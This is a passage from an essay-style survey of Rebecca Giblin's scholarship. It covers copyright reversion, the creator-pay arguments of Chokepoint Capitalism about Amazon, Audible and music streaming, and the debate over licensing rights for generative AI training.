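The 1.6% figure probably understates use among eligible people, because many registered works belong to employers or to creators who never transferred them. It also leaves out authors who negotiated better terms by citing their right to terminate. But a notice does not prove that the author recovered anything, since publishers can dispute it. It is unclear from the data how many authors gave up because of the procedure and how many had nothing worth reclaiming. Both explanations support a cheaper and earlier right, but if having nothing worth reclaiming is the more common reason, the typical author will gain little money.

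The pattern of use fits the traditional argument for reversion better than Giblin's. Dagan and Van Houweling (2025), in *Reconstructing Copyright Reversion*, describe the usual aim as giving the author of a surprise hit a "second bite at the apple". Giblin wants that too, but she also wants to recover the much larger number of books that were never hits. A system that requires authors to hire a lawyer is almost useless for these books.

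### The 2025 book

Yuvaraj and Giblin brought this research together in *Copyright Reversion*, which Cambridge University Press published online in September 2025 and made free to read. The book ends with eight principles for lawmakers. Yuvaraj and Giblin want reversion periods that are long enough to protect the original investment but differ by industry. Otherwise, they argue, whichever industry makes the best case for a long period will set the period for all of them. Their preferred model for keeping the rules up to date is French book publishing, where authors and publishers negotiate a binding code on what a publisher must do to keep its rights. The two sides reconsider the code every five years, and any changes apply to existing contracts.

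Several of the other principles draw on the failures of US law. One is that publishers should not be able to make authors sign away their reversion rights, including by choosing another country's law. In 2016 an English court held that members of Duran Duran had breached their contract by using their US termination rights, because English law governed the contract and they had promised their publisher worldwide rights for the full term of copyright. Yuvaraj and Giblin would also make reversion as cheap as possible and let unions enforce it, since authors may fear that a publisher will drop them if they complain.

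Some works need exceptions. A novelist who could withdraw the film rights after a film was made might demand an unreasonable share of its income or take it off the market. US law lets the film company keep using the film under the old terms. Yuvaraj and Giblin suggest letting the company do so but giving the novelist a right to fair payment.

The principles treat generative AI mainly as a way to lower costs. Cheaper translation and adaptation make it worthwhile to exploit rights that a publisher would once have left unused, so authors' ability to reclaim those rights matters more.

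The book closes with Giblin's 2018 proposal, including the author's domain, but treats 25 years as the longest period any industry should need. Yuvaraj and Giblin concede that automatic reversion can make works harder to find, a criticism others have made of Canada's law. They also ask for more research on use-it-or-lose-it rights in Europe. An EU directive lets authors reclaim works that a publisher is not exploiting, but a publisher that uses any of its rights in a work can apparently keep them all. Yuvaraj and Giblin expect this right to achieve little, and want researchers to compare it with laws that apply when exploitation is merely inadequate, in time for the EU's planned 2026 review of the directive.

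## Corporate power over creative work, and generative AI

Reversion would improve an author's position with a publisher, but the publisher may depend on a much more powerful company, such as Amazon. In *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022), Giblin and Cory Doctorow argue that a few of the companies that stand between creators and audiences have become powerful enough to take an unfair share of what creative work earns. Doctorow is a science fiction author who advises the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group.

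In *Keynote Rebecca Giblin*, her March 2023 talk at the open technology conference Everything Open, Giblin recalled that the book began in a taxi she shared with Doctorow in Melbourne in February 2017. They barely knew each other, but both were tired of having to choose between "big tech", which claims to represent users, and "big content", which claims to represent artists. They thought creators would get very little from either. When the pandemic disrupted her research plans three years later, Giblin started on the book, then emailed Doctorow to ask if he would write it with her.

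### How a chokepoint works

A monopsonist is a dominant buyer that can underpay its suppliers, whereas a monopolist is a dominant seller that can overcharge its customers. Few markets have only one buyer, and Giblin and Doctorow also use "monopsony" for markets where a handful of buyers dictate terms. Giblin's example for Australians is the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths, which most food producers need as customers.

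Giblin and Doctorow (2022) describe markets shaped like an hourglass in *Chokepoint Capitalism*, an article that shares its title with their book. Creators are at one end, audiences are at the other, and a powerful company sits at the narrow point between them. They accept that middlemen such as bookshops, agents and record labels do useful work, but object when everyone has to go through the same few.

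Amazon is their main example of how a company reaches this position. It attracts customers with low prices and convenience, then makes it hard for them to leave. Audible, its audiobook company, encrypts every title with digital rights management (DRM), so customers who switch to a rival must give up their old books or maintain two libraries. Giblin and Doctorow argue that DRM does little to prevent piracy, because tools for removing it are easy to find. But it does stop rivals from lawfully offering to import a customer's Audible library. In the United States, commercially supplying a tool for this purpose can bring a five-year prison sentence and a $500,000 fine.

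Once customers are on Amazon, publishers and authors have to be there too. Amazon can then demand larger discounts and higher fees, and use the money to undercut competitors that pay suppliers better. Newcomers also have reason to fear retaliation. Giblin says Amazon spent $200 million in one month fighting a website that sold nappies. She considers this a cheap way to warn investors away from Amazon's other markets.

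Audible's returns policy shows how this can affect authors. Subscribers could return an audiobook for a new credit even if they had finished and enjoyed it, and some used the service like a library. Audible took back the royalty each time. Independent authors, who might have spent US$10,000 making a recording, could not see the returns because their statements showed only sales minus returns. In October 2020 a glitch put three weeks of returns into one day's figures, and some authors found they had lost hundreds or even thousands of sales. The Perth writer Susan May then led a campaign that forced Audible to change some of its practices. Colleen Cross, a novelist and former forensic accountant, estimated the cost to authors at hundreds of millions of dollars, but Audible has not published the data needed to check her figure.

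Giblin and Doctorow partly blame American competition law. Over about 40 years, under the influence of the lawyer Robert Bork, courts and regulators came to judge companies mainly by their effect on consumers. A company that raised prices risked trouble, so squeezing suppliers was safer. Their account is broadly right, but the law has not ignored suppliers completely. In October 2022 a US court blocked Penguin Random House from buying its rival Simon & Schuster because the merger would probably have reduced the advances paid to some authors. *Get Big Fast* (Giblin and Doctorow), an extract from the book, explains such mergers as the publishers' response to Amazon's size.

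In *What is chokepoint capitalism, with authors Cory Doctorow and Rebecca Giblin*, an interview for the technology site The Verge, Patel suggested to Doctorow and Giblin that Amazon faces serious competition. They had been discussing Twitch, Amazon's live video service, which announced in 2022 that it would cut some leading streamers' share of subscription income from 70% to 50%. YouTube competes with Twitch, and Microsoft had paid stars to join a rival service that failed. Doctorow replied that the failure showed how hard it is to enter the market, and that a few large companies often arrive at similar terms without colluding. But a rival can also fail because people prefer the original, so this failure alone does not show that the market is hard to enter.

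### Where a music subscription goes

Music has chokepoints at two stages, the record label and the streaming service. Three companies control almost 70% of the world's recorded music market and own the three music publishers that control nearly 60% of song rights.

In Giblin's account, these labels decided how streaming would pay, because no service could launch without their recordings. They had built their catalogues partly by buying rights cheaply from struggling companies. Copyright lasts so long that these old recordings gave them power over a new technology, even though musicians no longer needed a label to make or distribute music. The cost and complexity of licensing also kept out smaller services that might have treated artists differently, leaving Spotify to compete mainly with services owned by big technology companies.

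Spotify pays roughly two-thirds of its music revenue to rights holders, according to Making Scene's *The Real Reason Streaming Pays So Little*. It pools the money and divides it by each rights holder's share of all streams. Suppose Spotify has only two subscribers, who each pay $15, and it keeps $10 and puts $20 in the pool. One subscriber plays a small band 100 times, and the other plays chart hits 900 times. The band's label receives $2 for its tenth of the streams, although the band's only fan contributed $10 to the pool. The label then takes its share. According to the book, 25% is becoming a standard royalty for the artist, and some labels pay 50%, especially if they have not paid an advance. At 25%, the band gets 50 cents.

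A "user-centric" system would divide each person's money among the artists that person plays. In this example, the label would receive $10 and the band $2.50. Giblin and Doctorow write that the streaming service Deezer had tried for years to test such a system, but that the major labels' resistance had prevented it. They take this as a sign that the labels know they are getting more than their fair share. The resistance suggests that the labels expected to lose money, but a company can oppose a loss without thinking its present share unfair. One critic they quote would welcome the change, but objects that it would make individual fans responsible for paying artists fairly, which he says should be the job of labels and streaming services.

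Pooling can help a small band whose fans listen more than average. An interview reposted on the music forum QuadraphonicQuad gives the example of a fan who plays one school band for ten hours a day. At three minutes a song and a penny a stream, the rate used elsewhere in the interview, this fan would generate about $60 a month from a $15 subscription. Artists lose out if their fans listen less than average. User-centric payment would move money between artists without adding any to the pool, so the choice between the two systems cannot by itself explain or fix low pay across the whole profession.

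Money that labels receive outside the normal royalty system is better evidence of their power. The same interview describes a case in which Spotify owes Sony $30 million, but Sony's streams add up to only $15 million. The other $15 million is "unattributed", meaning Sony does not owe it to any particular artist and can keep it. The major labels also acquired shares in Spotify, a combined 18% according to Tori Noble on the technology site Techdirt. An author's summary of the book's streaming chapter, reposted by Real Progressives, alleges that the labels then held down artists' pay so that Spotify would look more profitable before it sold shares to the public. The labels made billions from the sale. They also had "most favoured nation" terms, which generally entitle a company to any better deal a competitor gets. The summary says Spotify and the major labels used these terms to force their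 payment system on independent labels.

These arrangements help explain how labels could profit from streaming without sharing the gains with artists, but they do not show how much more a typical musician would earn in a fairer market. Giblin and Doctorow write in ProMarket's *Why Streaming Doesn't Pay* (2022) that "income from streaming is a joke" for all but the most successful artists. However, cheap recording and distribution have also greatly increased the number of artists competing for listeners.

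### Why more copyright may not raise pay

The usual answer to low pay is to give creators more copyright. Giblin and Doctorow compare this to giving more lunch money to a child whom bullies rob every day at the school gate. A musician who needs a label to reach an audience must sign over any new right along with the old ones. The label can then use that right to bargain with Spotify, and may pass on very little of the gains to the musician. In The Irish Times' *Big Tech shakedown* (2022), Giblin calls the promise that artists will benefit "a classic case of trickle-down economics".

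In the same interview, she supports stronger copyright when it gives creators new rights that they actually keep, and cites the European Union's 2019 copyright directive as an example. The directive entitles authors and performers to fair payment, to information about how others use their work, and to the return of some unused rights, which relates to her work on reversion.

### The remedies

The second half of the book is about solutions. Most of them would give creators either more information or a credible way to refuse a bad deal.

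Transparency comes first because, as the Audible case showed, authors cannot challenge a deduction they cannot see. In her talk, Giblin mentions a songwriter whose royalty statement ran to 3,000 pages without defining "unit". She also cites a Los Angeles firm that had carried out tens of thousands of audits, mostly of record labels, and had only once found an error in the artist's favour. Honest mistakes should go both ways, so the imbalance is striking, although artists who suspect underpayment are probably more likely to order an audit. Giblin notes that companies must already tell investors about anything likely to affect the share price, and thinks artists deserve similar treatment.

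People who know a deal is bad may still have to accept it, but collective action can change that. Four agencies dominated the representation of Hollywood writers and had begun arranging deals that benefited themselves at their clients' expense. The Writers Guild of America drew up a code of conduct, and 7,000 writers fired their agents in a single week. The agencies gave in after 22 months. Giblin says the writers won because Hollywood can manage without agents but not without writers. The book also describes Uber drivers whose contracts barred them from suing as a group. Thousands brought individual arbitration claims at once, and Uber settled for almost $150 million. Self-published authors would find collective action harder, since they work alone and have no union comparable to the Guild.

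Time limits on contracts, as in Giblin's reversion proposal, would let creators renegotiate. They would also gradually reduce the stock of old rights that labels can use against new streaming services, so even musicians with no rights to reclaim would benefit.

Interoperability means making products and services work with one another. For example, if Audible customers could move their books to another company's app, a rival that paid creators more could win them over without asking them to abandon what they had bought. Doctorow also wants people to have a right to leave a social network while staying in touch with those still on it. These changes would weaken a company's hold over its customers, and through that its hold over its suppliers.

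Minimum pay is for creators who would still have too little bargaining power. Giblin points out that only stars such as Taylor Swift can negotiate the standard terms. She welcomed the suggestion in the Australian government's January 2023 cultural policy that arts workers might get something like the industry-wide minimum conditions many employees have. The economics of monopsony offers some support for minimum pay. A dominant buyer may buy less than it would in a competitive market to keep the price down, so a modest minimum can raise pay without reducing the amount of work bought, but the buyer will commission less if the minimum is too high.

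Giblin also suggests that authors form a cooperative to sell audiobooks directly and keep more of the price. They would not need to bargain with a hostile company, but they would still have to attract customers away from Audible, so the idea would work much better alongside interoperability.

### Reception

Reviewers mostly accepted the book's account of the problem. *Freeing the arts from the markets* (2023), an essay in the Australian literary magazine Overland, credits the book with exposing "the dubious value of copyright for writers". *Cultural industries have been captured by billionaires*, a review in The Conversation, likewise describes a whole cultural economy controlled by huge corporations, from radio and live music to games and apps. Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia, was a little more reserved about the remedies, calling them "provocative, sometimes utopian" in an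 endorsement on the *Chokepoint Capitalism* page of the book's American publisher, Beacon Press.

A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Michael Rushton, who writes about the economics of the arts, raises a more basic objection. The participant doubts that Spotify has much market power, because listeners can still turn to file sharing, and thinks that consumers get most of the benefit from cheap music. Giblin's own work on file-sharing software supports the point about file sharing. But although free copies limit what Spotify can charge listeners (monopoly), they do little to limit its power over musicians (monopsony), because they give musicians no better-paying place to take their recordings. The objection does identify a real drawback of reform, since some of the money for better pay might have to come from higher subscription prices.

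### Generative AI

Generative AI systems produce text, images or music after training on enormous numbers of existing works. Creators therefore worry both that companies will use their work without paying and that the resulting systems will replace them.

Giblin asks whether AI creates a case for "rights to self". Her Melbourne Law School profile defines these as rights concerned with "what is due to us as humans", as distinct from the claims of machines and companies. Copyright does not separate people from companies, because a company can own it as fully as an author can. She presents rights to self as a question she is exploring, so it is too early to treat them as a proposal for a particular law. By the reasoning in *Chokepoint Capitalism*, the protection they gave would depend largely on whether people could sign them away. If people could, a studio or label might demand these rights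 in its standard contract.

Doctorow has applied the book's argument to AI training. On his website, he imagines that Congress gives creative workers the right to authorise or refuse training on their work. Employers would then insist that workers hand over this right, and could use it to build systems that let them dismiss as many workers as possible. Workers could refuse, but with only five major publishers, four major studios and three major labels, he thinks most who did so would remain obscure. Noble makes a related argument from the history of streaming, when labels often failed to share large licensing payments with artists. She sees no reason to expect labels to treat artists better over AI.

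The copyright scholar Graeme Austin made the opposing case in 2025, arguing that a right to license AI training gives creators something to sell. His argument is most convincing for creators who still own their copyright, such as self-published authors, or who can license as a group. Doctorow's argument is stronger for people who must assign their rights to get work. But even they might not be better off without the right, since AI companies could then use their work without paying anyone.

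The Australian government refused to create a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025 and again in July 2026. In early November, Bledsoe (2026) reported in *WTF now?! #59* that the argument over an exception had expanded to include constitutional concerns.
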